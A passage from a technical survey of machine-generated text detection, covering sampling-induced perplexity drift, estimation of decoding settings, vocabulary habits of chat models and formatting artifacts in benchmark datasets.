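Untruncated sampling doesn't remove the tail, but it allows errors to build up. Zellers and colleagues measured GROVER-Mega's perplexity at each position in an article. Perplexity was higher on the model's own untruncated text than on human text, and the difference grew as the article went on. Truncating at p = 0.96 lowered the perplexity and made it rise less. A longer article therefore gives a detector more evidence of accumulated errors if the generator didn't truncate, and of the missing tail if it did. Zellers and colleagues also found longer articles easier to classify.

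GROVER is not unusual in this. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, reported that GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on real web text and 61.2 on its own long generations. Three other models drifted in the same direction, by 23% to 66%. They also proved a bound on how large the drift can be. Let ε be the model's average error per token, measured as the extra surprise it suffers compared with perfect predictions, let T be the length of the text and M the size of the vocabulary. For a slightly smoothed version of the model, the difference between the entropy per token of its own text and its average surprise on human text is at most

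√(2ε(T + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε)/T)

With ε = 0.01, T = 200 and M = 50,000, the bound is about 22. The entropy of a single token can't exceed log M, which is about 11, so the bound rules out nothing. This is a worst case, but it shows that even when a model predicts the next word of human text very well, there may be no guarantee about what it will write over a few hundred words.

To explain why larger models hardly reduce this drift, Cao and colleagues studied a simplified generator that goes off course whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. More training data gives it further examples of the old rare tokens but also introduces new ones. In ordinary text, where a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank, the chance of going off course barely falls as the data grows. In computer code, token frequencies drop faster with rank, and the chance falls at a moderate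 rate. Their measurements on real models roughly agree. For code, the difference between the entropy of generated text and the surprisal of human text shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.3, so a model would need to be about 2,000 times larger to reduce it to a tenth. Drift should therefore be a more durable cue in untruncated prose than in untruncated code.

### Where detection is hardest

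Lowering p reduces the drift but cuts off more of the tail. Zellers and colleagues expected detection to be hardest at some intermediate p, and for GROVER-Mega's articles it was hardest at about 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the detector.

The value of p that made detection hardest was considerably lower for BERT-Large than for GROVER-Large. Zellers and colleagues think that BERT models the language differently and gets little information from the missing tail. On that account, lowering p removes the oddities that BERT relied on and adds little that it can use, while GROVER soon starts to detect the missing tail. Someone trying to evade a particular detector could choose the p that is hardest for it, without otherwise improving the articles.

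Matching the average perplexity of human text would not remove the cue. In the Llama texts of Dubois and colleagues, the average was below the human level at p = 0.9 and above it at p = 0.95, so some value in between should match. Text sampled at that value would still lack the most surprising tokens, so it would need too many moderately surprising ones to reach the same average. A detector that looked at the whole distribution of surprise could detect this excess.

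Other studies partly support the idea that detection is hardest within a certain range of p. Solaiman and colleagues compared text sampled without truncation, with top-k, and with nucleus sampling at p between 0.8 and 1, and found the nucleus samples hardest to classify. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that the AUC of their two-number detectors fell steadily from 0.978 at p = 0.6 to 0.935 at p = 0.95. That was the highest value they tried, so they couldn't test whether detection becomes easier again closer to 1. The software they used may have applied additional truncation by default.

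### Is a generator its own best detector?

Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best models for generating fake news are also the best for detecting it, and that developers should therefore release them. Their reason was the missing tail, since GROVER can identify where its own tail begins more accurately than any other model can.

OpenAI's experiments later in 2019 gave evidence against this argument. RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides and isn't designed to generate text, so by the argument above it should be bad at finding GPT-2's tail. Yet when Solaiman and colleagues trained both as detectors, RoBERTa was consistently more accurate than a GPT-2 model of the same size. OpenAI's detector with the 95% detection rate was a RoBERTa model less than a quarter of the size of the GPT-2 model whose text it detected. Solaiman and colleagues describe their findings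 as "in part contrary" to GROVER's and suggest that reading in both directions makes a model more flexible as a detector.

The GROVER table gives little support to the idea that a detector should share the generator's architecture. GPT-2 has the same architecture as GROVER and processes text in the same direction, but at equal size it scored 9 points less than GROVER on GROVER-Mega's text. It was only 2 points ahead of BERT-Large there, and behind it on text from the two smaller generators. GROVER's distinguishing feature is its training on the same news as the generator. Zellers and colleagues gave BERT some extra training on that news, but only about one twenty-eighth as many passages as GROVER-Mega had processed by the time it became a detector.

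The amount of labelled data could explain much of the disagreement. For each model size and sampling method, OpenAI's dataset has 50 times as many machine-written training samples as the GROVER experiment used. A detector with the generator's probabilities built in needs fewer examples to find the gap, and that advantage may fade once other detectors have enough examples. This is a guess, since the two projects also differed in their generators, human text and range of p.

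OpenAI compared detectors matched by size, so its results don't show how well the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 would have detected its own text if trained to do so. But they do rule out the strong form of the GROVER claim, that only the generator or a close relative can reliably detect the generator's text. Garcés Arias and colleagues provide more evidence against it. They computed their two numbers with OPT-2.7B, which had written none of the texts, and still got an average AUC of 0.956 on nucleus samples. Many of those samples were easier to detect because they used much lower values of p than GROVER's hardest range. Access to the generator helps much more with finding the exact edge of the nucleus than with noticing that a text is too predictable overall.

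### Recovering the decoding settings

Companies often keep their decoding settings private, so a detector may not know p. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider can often infer p by sending the system the same prompt many times.

If a model is asked thousands of times for a random capital letter and gives only ten different letters, truncation has probably cut off the other sixteen. To find k, the number of words that top-k sampling keeps, researchers asked for random nouns and random adverbs, up to 3,200 times each, and counted the different first words. Under top-k sampling, both counts approach k. Under nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely words until their probabilities total p, the counts differ because reaching p takes more words when the model spreads its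 probability more widely. If the counts remain different as more replies are collected, the system isn't using top-k.

Finding p also requires a known language model. One prompt was "She came to visit in the month of". If the system only ever names seven months, the estimate from this prompt is the total probability that the known model gives to its seven most likely answers. The final estimate of p is the average of this total and the result from a second prompt about dates in March.

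The method worked well on open models. For k between 1 and 500, the average error ranged from 0.9 to 2.3 across models. When the smallest GPT-2 was the known model, the estimate of p was within 0.05 of the true value 93% of the time for that same model and 77% to 88% of the time for three other open models. The estimate was that close only 23% of the time for GPT-3, whose probabilities were less similar to those of the smallest GPT-2.

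Ippolito and colleagues also tested ChatGPT in December 2022 and January 2023. When they asked it to roll a 20-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. Their estimates of p from four prompts ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 and averaged 0.81. This average is doubtful because they couldn't check it and, as they acknowledge, such a bias can have other causes. Training a model to follow instructions also concentrates its probabilities, so ChatGPT might never have produced the other six numbers even without truncation.

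This approach needs repeated access to the system, but a detector usually has only a finished text. Other researchers have trained classifiers to recognise a GROVER model's settings from the word counts of its articles. Someone who knows the model and the prompt could in principle estimate p more directly by adding up, for each token, the probabilities of the tokens ranked above it. In a nucleus-sampled text these totals never reach p, and in a long text the largest should come close to it.

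*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) similarly estimates the temperature at which a given model would have been most likely to produce a text. At that temperature, the text's tokens are on average as probable under the model as tokens sampled from the model would be. The method also works on human writing, and with Qwen3 14B as the model, most of the collections tested had an estimated temperature close to 1. Jokes, maths problems and one set of news articles measured 1.1, and Python code 0.9.

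An estimate of 0.7 for ordinary prose would therefore be suspicious. Truncation should also lower the estimate, because it too removes improbable tokens. But text sampled from the same model at temperature 1 without truncation would get an estimate of about 1, like most human writing.

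## Word frequency and word choice as a cue

A detector can also count words instead of using a language model's probabilities. OpenAI published such a baseline with its GPT-2 dataset. Clark and colleagues found it about 11 points more accurate than their threshold on total probability for top-k text from the largest GPT-2.

### OpenAI's word-count baseline

The baseline uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives rare words more weight than common ones. In its usual form, the value of a term in a document is

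(count in the document) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the term. In a collection of 500,000 documents, a word found in half of them gets 0.69 per occurrence, and a word found in 5,000 gets 4.6. Clark and colleagues computed these values for single words and for pairs of neighbouring words. They then trained a logistic regression, a classifier that weights these values and adds them up. The pairs preserve a little word order, and the classifier has no other information about it.

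| GPT-2 parameters, as Clark and colleagues count them | Accuracy, untruncated | Accuracy, top-k, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 345 million | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 762 million | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 74.3% | 92.7% |

Detection accuracy falls by 14 points from the smallest model to the largest on untruncated samples, but by only 4 on top-k samples. A plausible reason is that a better model matches human word frequencies more closely, but top-k sampling removes rare words however good the model is.

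Accuracy also depended on length and was about 15 points lower on documents of 500 characters. When OpenAI further trained the largest GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the detection rate for its top-k text dropped from 92.7% to 70.2%, and about half of that drop came from the reviews being shorter.

Clark and colleagues noticed that truncated sampling also changes the mix of parts of speech, producing too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. There are many names and each is improbable, so a fixed cutoff removes most of them. Suppose that at the start of a sentence the model gives 60% of its probability to 20 generic words such as "he", "she" and "the", and spreads the other 40% evenly over 4,000 names. Top-k sampling with k = 40 would keep only 20 of the names, and their share would fall from 40% to 0.3%. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.96 would keep 3,600 names, with a share of 37.5%. Real names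 are much less evenly spread, but the example shows why word counts work better on top-k text than on nucleus samples.

### The first token

The effect of top-k is strongest at the beginning of a text. Without a prompt, GPT-2 always gives the same probabilities for the first token, so with k = 40 every text begins with one of the same 40 tokens. Ippolito and colleagues found that BERT could classify such text with about 90% accuracy from its first two tokens. A rule that flagged every text beginning with one of those 40 tokens would catch all the machine texts, and it would reach 90% accuracy if 80% of human texts began with any other token.

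GPT-2 then continued one token of human text, so that every human passage had a machine counterpart with the same first token. Accuracy on two-token passages fell to about 65%. Even on 192-token passages, accuracy on top-k text was 6 points lower with the one-token prompt. Accuracy on nucleus samples changed less, because nucleus sampling without a prompt could choose among 3,075 first tokens on average.

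Ippolito and colleagues also report from the same experiments that top-k puts up to 80% of its probability on the 500 most common tokens, while human text and the other sampling methods spread the same share over at least 1,100. Their main text applies this finding to whole passages, but the graph's caption limits it to the first token generated in each passage. The caption is more specific and probably right. If so, the passages must have had the one-token prompt, since without it top-k would draw every first token from the same 40 tokens.

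A 2019 study by See and colleagues, which Ippolito and colleagues cite, gives better evidence about whole texts. It found that the smallest GPT-2 needed top-k sampling with k = 1,000 to use rare words about as often as people do.

### Guessing GROVER's settings from its words

In *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) tested how much word counts reveal about a generator's settings. They had GROVER write articles based on about 90,000 news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. In each of ten tasks, a classifier had to identify which of three or five settings had produced an article. The simplest classifier averaged learned vectors for the words and ignored their order. The most elaborate, a small Transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2 and BERT), could use word order. The table shows four of the tasks and the overall average.

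| Setting to guess | Chance | Bag of words | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95 | 33.3% | 69.2% | 70.2% |
| k = 10, 30 or 50 | 33.3% | 62.8% | 63.4% |
| Base, Large or Mega model | 33.3% | 43.7% | 42.2% |
| Prompt of 10, 20 or 30 tokens | 33.3% | 34.7% | 34.4% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 29.3% | 47.9% | 48.7% |

Tay and colleagues found that word order hardly helped identify a text generator's settings, and concluded that these settings leave traces mostly in word choice. This makes sense for top-p and top-k sampling, because both remove improbable words.

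A stronger classifier might still have found evidence in word order. The Transformer had four layers and learned only from the articles in the experiment, whereas BERT starts with extensive training on other text. The ten tasks also compare GROVER's text only with other GROVER text. When Tay and colleagues added human articles as an extra category, the Transformer's average lead grew from 0.9 to 1.9 points, which is still small.

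### What word counts miss

Ippolito and colleagues found a much larger gap between a bag-of-words classifier and BERT in telling human from machine text. On 192-token passages, the bag-of-words classifier reached 79% accuracy on top-k text, 60% on nucleus samples and 59% on untruncated samples, which was 9, 21 and 20 points below BERT. Word counts alone therefore detected top-k text fairly well but did little better than guessing on the other two.

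Document length could explain most of the gap between the 59% and OpenAI's 77% on untruncated text from a GPT-2 of the same size. OpenAI's baseline lost 15 points on short documents. Subtracting those points gives 62% for untruncated text and 79% for top-k, close to the results of Ippolito and colleagues.

They interpret BERT's lead as a sign that detection requires "complex sequence-based understanding". That may overstate what BERT does. Its lead could also come from learning which words usually follow which, or how predictable each word is in its context, without detecting contradictions or false statements.

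### Measures of lexical diversity

Instead of tracking particular words, a detector can measure how varied the vocabulary is. In "the cat slept and the dog slept too", there are eight words, six of them different. The common measures are:

- Type–token ratio: the number of different words divided by the total number, here 6/8, or 0.75.
- MTLD (measure of textual lexical diversity): the average number of words it takes for the type–token ratio to fall below a threshold, usually 0.72.
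- Hapax ratio: the share of the different words that occur exactly once, here 4/6, or 0.67.
- Simpson's index: the chance that two randomly drawn words are the same, here 0.19. Some researchers subtract it from 1, so that higher values mean more variety.
- Zipf exponent: how steeply frequency falls from the most common word to the rarest.
- Heaps exponent: how quickly new words keep appearing as a text gets longer.

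Dubois and colleagues computed most of these for human texts and for Llama texts produced with 37 sampling settings. The table below includes a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already in the text.

| Text | MTLD | Simpson's index × 100 | Zipf exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 38.5 | 0.87 | 1.29 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 69.8 | 0.74 | 1.21 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 75.7 | 0.71 | 1.23 |
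| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 83.7 | 0.67 | 1.19 |
| Human | 94.6 | 0.66 | 1.20 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 102.5 | 0.62 | 1.17 |
| Untruncated | 121.4 | 0.57 | 1.12 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 428.2 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 15,264.9 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

Diversity has the same weakness as perplexity. Cautious and permissive sampling settings put it on opposite sides of the human value, and nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 brings it very close to that value. The hapax ratio is an even weaker cue, because it is about 33% at temperatures of both 0.7 and 1.3, compared with 35% for human text.

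The MTLD of 15,265 is far longer than any of the texts, which averaged 443 tokens at that temperature. Dubois and colleagues must have calculated it on many texts joined together, so the table describes collections of texts and doesn't show how well MTLD would classify a single passage.

The type–token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, found that GPT-3.5 had one of the highest ratios among the models they compared, and attributed this largely to its short answers.

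### The word habits of chat models

Chat models also use certain words unusually often. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3) wrote a response. They also trained classifiers to tell apart four base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The data included no human text, so the results are about differences between models. Chance accuracy is 20% for the chat models and 25% for the base models.

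| Text given to the classifier | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |

Shuffling the words destroys grammar and meaning but lowers accuracy by only 6 points for the chat models. A logistic regression on TF-IDF values, similar to OpenAI's 2019 baseline, reached 85.5% accuracy. Its most useful features included "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy, probably because chat models often open with words like "Certainly!". GPT-2's first token was a useful cue because it was chosen from only 40 options.

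When another model paraphrased the responses or translated them into Chinese, classifiers trained on the new versions still told the models apart with 91% to 92% accuracy. The models must therefore differ in what they include and how they arrange it, as well as in vocabulary.

Word choice changes from one generation of models to the next. Rudnicka and Juzek compared essays from a 2024 collection with new essays from six mostly newer models, using the same prompts and nearly the same sampling settings. In essays about health misinformation, words such as "individuals", "significant" and "promote" marked the older group, while "because", "truth", "real" and "not" marked the newer one. Models of the same generation also differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 30,612 contractions per million words, while GPT-5.4 Mini used 1,236. A detector that treated contractions as a sign of human writing would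 do badly on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some habits of the newest models are harder to count. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) uses current language models as detectors, which list the traits they find. Gemini's texts have many adjectives, intensifiers and clichés, which a word count could detect. GPT's have hedged claims and aphorisms, and Claude's have dry wit and quiet endings. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 share Claude's traits, and Grok 4.7 shares GPT's, so a detector that relies on these traits may attribute a text to the wrong company's model.

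### Excess words in published writing

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for such words without labelled machine text. They analysed 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they compared p, the share of 2024 abstracts that contained it, with q, the share expected if its 2021–2022 trend had continued. They measured excess use with the difference p − q, which suits common words, and the ratio p/q, which suits rare ones.

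"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. In 2024, 454 words passed the threshold for excess use, compared with a peak of 190 during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nearly all the pandemic words were content words, such as "remdesivir", while 379 of the 2024 words were style words.

To estimate how many abstracts were processed with a language model, Kobak and colleagues measured the excess share that contained at least one word from a chosen group. A group of 291 rare words gave 13.6%, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. They conclude that models processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts. The true share could be higher, since a processed abstract may contain none of the words, or lower if people have started using these words themselves.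 *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites a study by Yakura and colleagues in which the use of "delve" in unscripted English speech rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release. Kobak and colleagues expect people's adoption of such words to have a much smaller and slower effect than direct use of the models.

Their method measures a whole collection and can't identify individual abstracts. The ratio for "delves" implies that about 27 of every 28 abstracts containing it in 2024 were in excess of the number expected from the trend. The word was therefore strong evidence that year that a language model had processed an abstract, but most processed abstracts don't contain it. "Potential" is far more common and therefore much weaker evidence. The shifts in news writing are smaller. According to *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), "additionally"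 became 49% more frequent in English news between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, and "captivated" became 71% more frequent.

### Habits from sampling and habits from training

Truncation explains why machine-generated text lacks names and rare words, but it can't easily explain why "delve" is overused. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 divides the probabilities of the tokens it keeps by at least 0.9, so it makes a token at most 11% more likely at each step. Top-k sampling with a small k, or a low temperature, can have a larger effect, but mostly on tokens that the model already favours.

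Training after the base stage can change word frequencies far more. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and Instruct versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base version to 124.9 in the Instruct version, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The 0.6 comes from only one or two occurrences, so the size of the increase for "nuanced" is uncertain. Of the 814 words that the Instruct version used significantly more than the base version, 813 were also significantly more common than in the human originals.

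Juzek and Ward suspect that language models overuse certain words because of preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. To test this, they showed participants 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length. In each pair, one abstract had many of the overused words and the other had few. Participants preferred the version with more of them 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant margin that training could amplify. But when that version contained "nuanced", the word whose use had increased the most, participants chose it only 46.6% of the time.

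The comparison of the two Llama versions can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the Instruct version also had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Juzek and Ward consider supervised fine-tuning an unlikely cause, but other evidence suggests it matters a great deal. *The One-Word Census* (2026) tested OLMo 3.1 32B at each stage of training by prompting it roughly 200 times to pick a word. The base model never answered "serendipity", but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. Its share fell to 7% after preference training and 2% after reinforcement learning, though this result covers only one word and one prompt.

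In a more direct test, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one base model on responses from Llama and, separately, on responses from Gemma. A classifier told the two resulting models apart with 98.9% accuracy. Fine-tuning on a model's responses can therefore be enough to pass on its habits, although the classifier may have used more than vocabulary.

Training may also make the traces of sampling fainter. Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish sampling methods in text from an Instruct version of Llama and reached at most 59.6% accuracy on any pair, where chance is 50%. In GROVER's articles, a bag-of-words classifier identified which of three values of p was used with 69% accuracy, where chance is 33%. The two experiments used different models and settings, but a difference in this direction would make sense if an instruction-trained model has fewer plausible next tokens for truncation to remove.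 *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured this narrowing in OLMo-2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced the effective number of choices by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, preference training had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning.

A shortage of proper nouns pointed to truncated sampling in GPT-2's text, but in a chat model's text it may also reflect how the developer trained the model. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared news paragraphs by older base models and newer instruction-trained ones, all sampled with the same settings (temperature 0.7, p = 0.92, k = 50). The newer models avoided specifics such as names, dates and measurements, which Gude and colleagues attribute to greater caution about factual errors. The prompts differed between the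 two groups, so training may not be the whole explanation.

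## Formatting and data-collection differences as a cue

Sampling settings and training both change the words in machine text. The human and machine texts in a dataset can also differ because researchers gathered them in different ways. GLTR's use of children's books and scientific abstracts as human text was an early example. Many of these collection artifacts are in the formatting, where readers seldom look.

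### A classifier that never sees a word

Voznyuk and Grabovoy looked for such artifacts in ten sets of English scientific texts from six published resources. They trained a logistic regression on 27 features of each document, none of which identifies individual words. Four measure size, and four measure general properties of the words, such as their average length. Ten are rates of punctuation marks, and five cover other surface marks, such as digits and capital letters. The last four measure formatting: line breaks, runs of whitespace, curly quotation marks and long dashes.

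Their scores are macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of texts with that label that deserve it) and recall (the share of the class that the classifier finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. On a balanced set, a classifier that always answers "machine" has an F1 of 0.667 for machine text and 0 for human text, so its macro-F1 is 0.333.

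The 27 features scored between 0.833 and 0.997 on the ten sets. The table shows seven of them. Normalising a text means replacing its line breaks and runs of whitespace with single spaces, and its curly quotes and long dashes with plain ones.

| Texts | 27 features, macro-F1 | After normalising | Four formatting features, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
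| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| M4, peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| IDMGSP, paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

Formatting matters most in the three sets of arXiv abstracts. The median line length is 76 characters in the human abstracts, which suggests source files with a limit of 80, and about 480 in the unwrapped machine abstracts. In M4 and SemEval-2024, every human abstract contains a double space, but only about 2% of the machine ones do. This is why the double-space check is 99% accurate on the SemEval-2024 abstracts.

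The SemEval-2024 and COLING-2025 detection competitions built on M4's data, so they inherited the problem. The difference in double spaces was gone by COLING-2025, but 90.6% of human abstracts still had line breaks, compared with 26.3% of machine-generated ones.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy point out that the 27 features match or beat the winners of these competitions. The comparison is loose, because the competitions also covered other kinds of text. They also write that the features outperformed every detector they evaluated on the arXiv abstracts. This holds for the three detectors in their main comparison, the best of which reached 0.868, but a RoBERTa model they trained later scored at least 0.995 on all three sets.

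### Testing whether a detector uses the cue

A detector may not use a cue that is present in a dataset, either because it learned from other data or because it can't register the cue. To test whether detectors use formatting, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the formatting of machine-generated texts without changing the words.

They first measured line lengths and the rates of double spaces, curly quotes and long dashes in the human and machine texts of each set. A program then stripped the formatting from each machine text and made two new versions, one with typical human formatting and one with typical machine formatting. The version with machine formatting is a control, since any reformatting might disturb a detector. The program also checked that the letters and digits were unchanged.

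Let T be the set of machine texts that the detector originally labels correctly. Let H be the number of these that it labels "human" after they get human formatting, and M the number that it labels "human" after they get machine formatting. The placebo-corrected Artifact Reliance Score is

(H − M) / |T|

If a detector correctly labels 200 machine abstracts, and human formatting reverses 110 of those decisions while the placebo reverses 10, the score is (110 − 10)/200, or 0.5.

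T is not a random sample. A weak detector may recognise only the texts with the most machine-like formatting, and human formatting changes those texts the most. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore prefer a second measure, which covers all the machine texts. It is the detector's average score for the placebo versions minus its average score for the versions with human formatting. A higher score means that the detector rates a text as more machine-like.

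They tested three public detectors, none of them trained on these datasets. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes how each was made. The HC3 detector is a RoBERTa model trained on human and ChatGPT answers to about 27,000 questions. The GPT-2 detector is one of OpenAI's detectors from 2019. RADAR was trained alongside a paraphrasing model that was trained to fool it.

| Texts | HC3: decisions reversed | HC3: score shift | GPT-2: decisions reversed | GPT-2: score shift | RADAR: decisions reversed | RADAR: score shift |
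|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv | 45.3% | +0.200 | 34.3% | +0.137 | 17.7% | −0.006 |
| M4, arXiv | 57.9% | +0.267 | 23.0% | +0.121 | 5.4% | −0.019 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv | 42.3% | +0.207 | 34.7% | +0.138 | 11.5% | +0.013 |
| IDMGSP | −33.9% | −0.171 | −0.5% | −0.005 | 3.5% | +0.046 |
| CHEAT | −1.6% | −0.010 | 0.4% | 0.000 | 0.0% | +0.001 |

In Voznyuk and Grabovoy's detailed results, re-wrapping reverses 42–58% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions on arXiv abstracts. The abstract of their paper puts the reversal rate at 20–27%, probably because it mislabels the score shift, which ranges from 0.20 to 0.27. That figure doesn't match the reversals as a share of all machine abstracts either, which is only 14–21% because the detector recognised just 32–44% of them before re-wrapping.

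The evidence that RADAR relies on formatting is weak. On the SemEval-2024 abstracts, human formatting reversed a net 17.7% of its correct decisions but hardly changed its average score. RADAR had recognised only 113 of the 500 machine abstracts, so the 17.7% represents about 20 texts. The two measures can also differ because the reversal rate counts only changes from right to wrong, while rises and falls in score can cancel out in the average.

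The IDMGSP introductions serve as a control because the cue is the opposite there, with line breaks in about 24% of the machine texts and none of the human ones. If the results came only from the choice of texts in T, the score should still be positive. Instead, machine formatting reversed 41.8% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions and human formatting only 7.9%. The detector apparently treats line breaks as a sign of a human author even in a dataset where only machine texts have them. On CHEAT, where the two classes have nearly the same formatting, the effect was close to zero.

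The effect is also one-sided. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine formatting to correctly labelled human texts, no detector's label changed for more than 2% of them. Removing line breaks from a human abstract is therefore unlikely to get it flagged as machine-generated, although adding them to a machine-generated abstract can hide it from the HC3 detector.

### The evidence from RAID

According to Voznyuk and Grabovoy, Dugan and colleagues noticed formatting differences in their own benchmark, RAID, including numbered lists in machine-written recipes and regularly spaced line breaks, and judged the effect on detection to be small. This doesn't contradict the arXiv results, because the size of an artifact depends on how researchers collected the texts, and RAID draws on a wide range of sources. Dugan and colleagues also tested ready-made detectors rather than training their own on RAID,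 so those detectors had no opportunity to learn RAID's particular artifacts.

Their tests of deliberate changes to machine text show that formatting can greatly affect one detector. In one test they put a blank line at half of the sentence boundaries, and in another they added extra spaces at about 20% of the gaps between words. The table gives the share of machine texts that each detector caught, at thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered human texts.

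| Change | HC3 detector | GPT-2 detector (small version) | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 59.1% | 70.9% |
| Blank lines | 5.2% | 56.9% | 73.7% |
| Extra spaces | 0.1% | 45.2% | 66.1% |

The HC3 detector again depends most on formatting. These tests have no placebo, so some of the loss from extra spaces may come from disrupting the tokens in general. But the tests cover news, recipes, poems and other texts, which suggests that the detector's weakness isn't confined to scientific abstracts.

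### Training without the formatting

Whether a detector can learn the line-break cue depends on its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks and repeated spaces. The tokenizer of DeBERTa, a related model, discards them, so it produces the same tokens for a text and its normalised version. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained both models on the arXiv abstracts, RoBERTa scored 0.995 to 0.997 and DeBERTa scored 0.687 to 0.773. Someone unaware of the tokenizer difference might conclude from these scores that RoBERTa was much better at recognising machine writing.

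RoBERTa's advantage disappeared on other data. After training on any of the three arXiv sets, RoBERTa scored 0.333 on each of the four sets outside the M4 family, the score a detector gets by giving every text the same label. Normalising the texts before training raised its average on those four sets to 0.652, a large improvement but still poor, since random guessing would score about 0.5.

Across all ten sets the benefit was smaller. Normalising lowered RoBERTa's average on the kind of text it had trained on from 0.981 to 0.907 and raised its average on the other sets from 0.662 to 0.692. Voznyuk and Grabovoy emphasise that the gap between the two averages shrank from 0.320 to 0.216. About 70% of that reduction comes from the lower score on the familiar kind of text, so it mostly reflects the loss of an easy cue.

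Reducing the weight of training examples that were easy for the 27-feature classifier did worse than normalising alone, because almost every arXiv abstract was easy and very little was left to learn from.

Some dataset defects barely inflate the scores. M4 stores each human arXiv abstract about five times, once for each text generator, so copies of the same abstract can end up in both the training and test data. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy kept near-duplicates on the same side of the split in all ten sets, RoBERTa's average score fell by only 0.005.

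The 27-feature score is a good warning that a dataset contains cues a detector may use. Across the ten sets, it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the HC3 detector's reliance on formatting. But it didn't predict how much accuracy a newly trained detector would lose on other datasets (correlation −0.16). Both figures are rough because they come from only ten sets.

### Leftover chat phrases

Machine texts can also contain phrases that were never meant to be part of the text. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (Dingfelder and Riess, 2025) reports that in DetectRL, a benchmark with texts from four models, 94.7% of the texts from an early Claude model contained an introduction such as "Here is". The texts from Google's PaLM included about 1,700 refusals.

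A RoBERTa detector trained on the Claude texts was 99.9% accurate on ordinary texts, but it labelled 492 of 560 human texts as machine-generated when the phrase "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title" was added to the start of each. After being retrained on data with such phrases removed, it mislabelled only 16.

Cleaning the data didn't help the detector with unfamiliar text. Dingfelder and Riess trained one version on Claude's original arXiv abstracts and another on the cleaned ones, then tested both on other kinds of text and other models in DetectRL. The version trained on the original abstracts had an AUC of 0.88, and the one trained on the cleaned abstracts had about 0.85. The detector had evidently learned other cues alongside the phrases, whereas RoBERTa in the arXiv experiment seems to have learned little except formatting. The comparison isn't exact, because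 the DetectRL tests stayed within one benchmark.

### Different datasets, different leading features

If detectors learned general signs of machine writing, the same features should matter in every dataset. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, tested this with 38 features measuring length, vocabulary, grammar and style. For each of two competition datasets, PAN CLEF 2025 and COLING-2025, they kept the 30 most useful features and trained four types of classifier. They then used SHAP to divide each prediction into contributions from the individual features.

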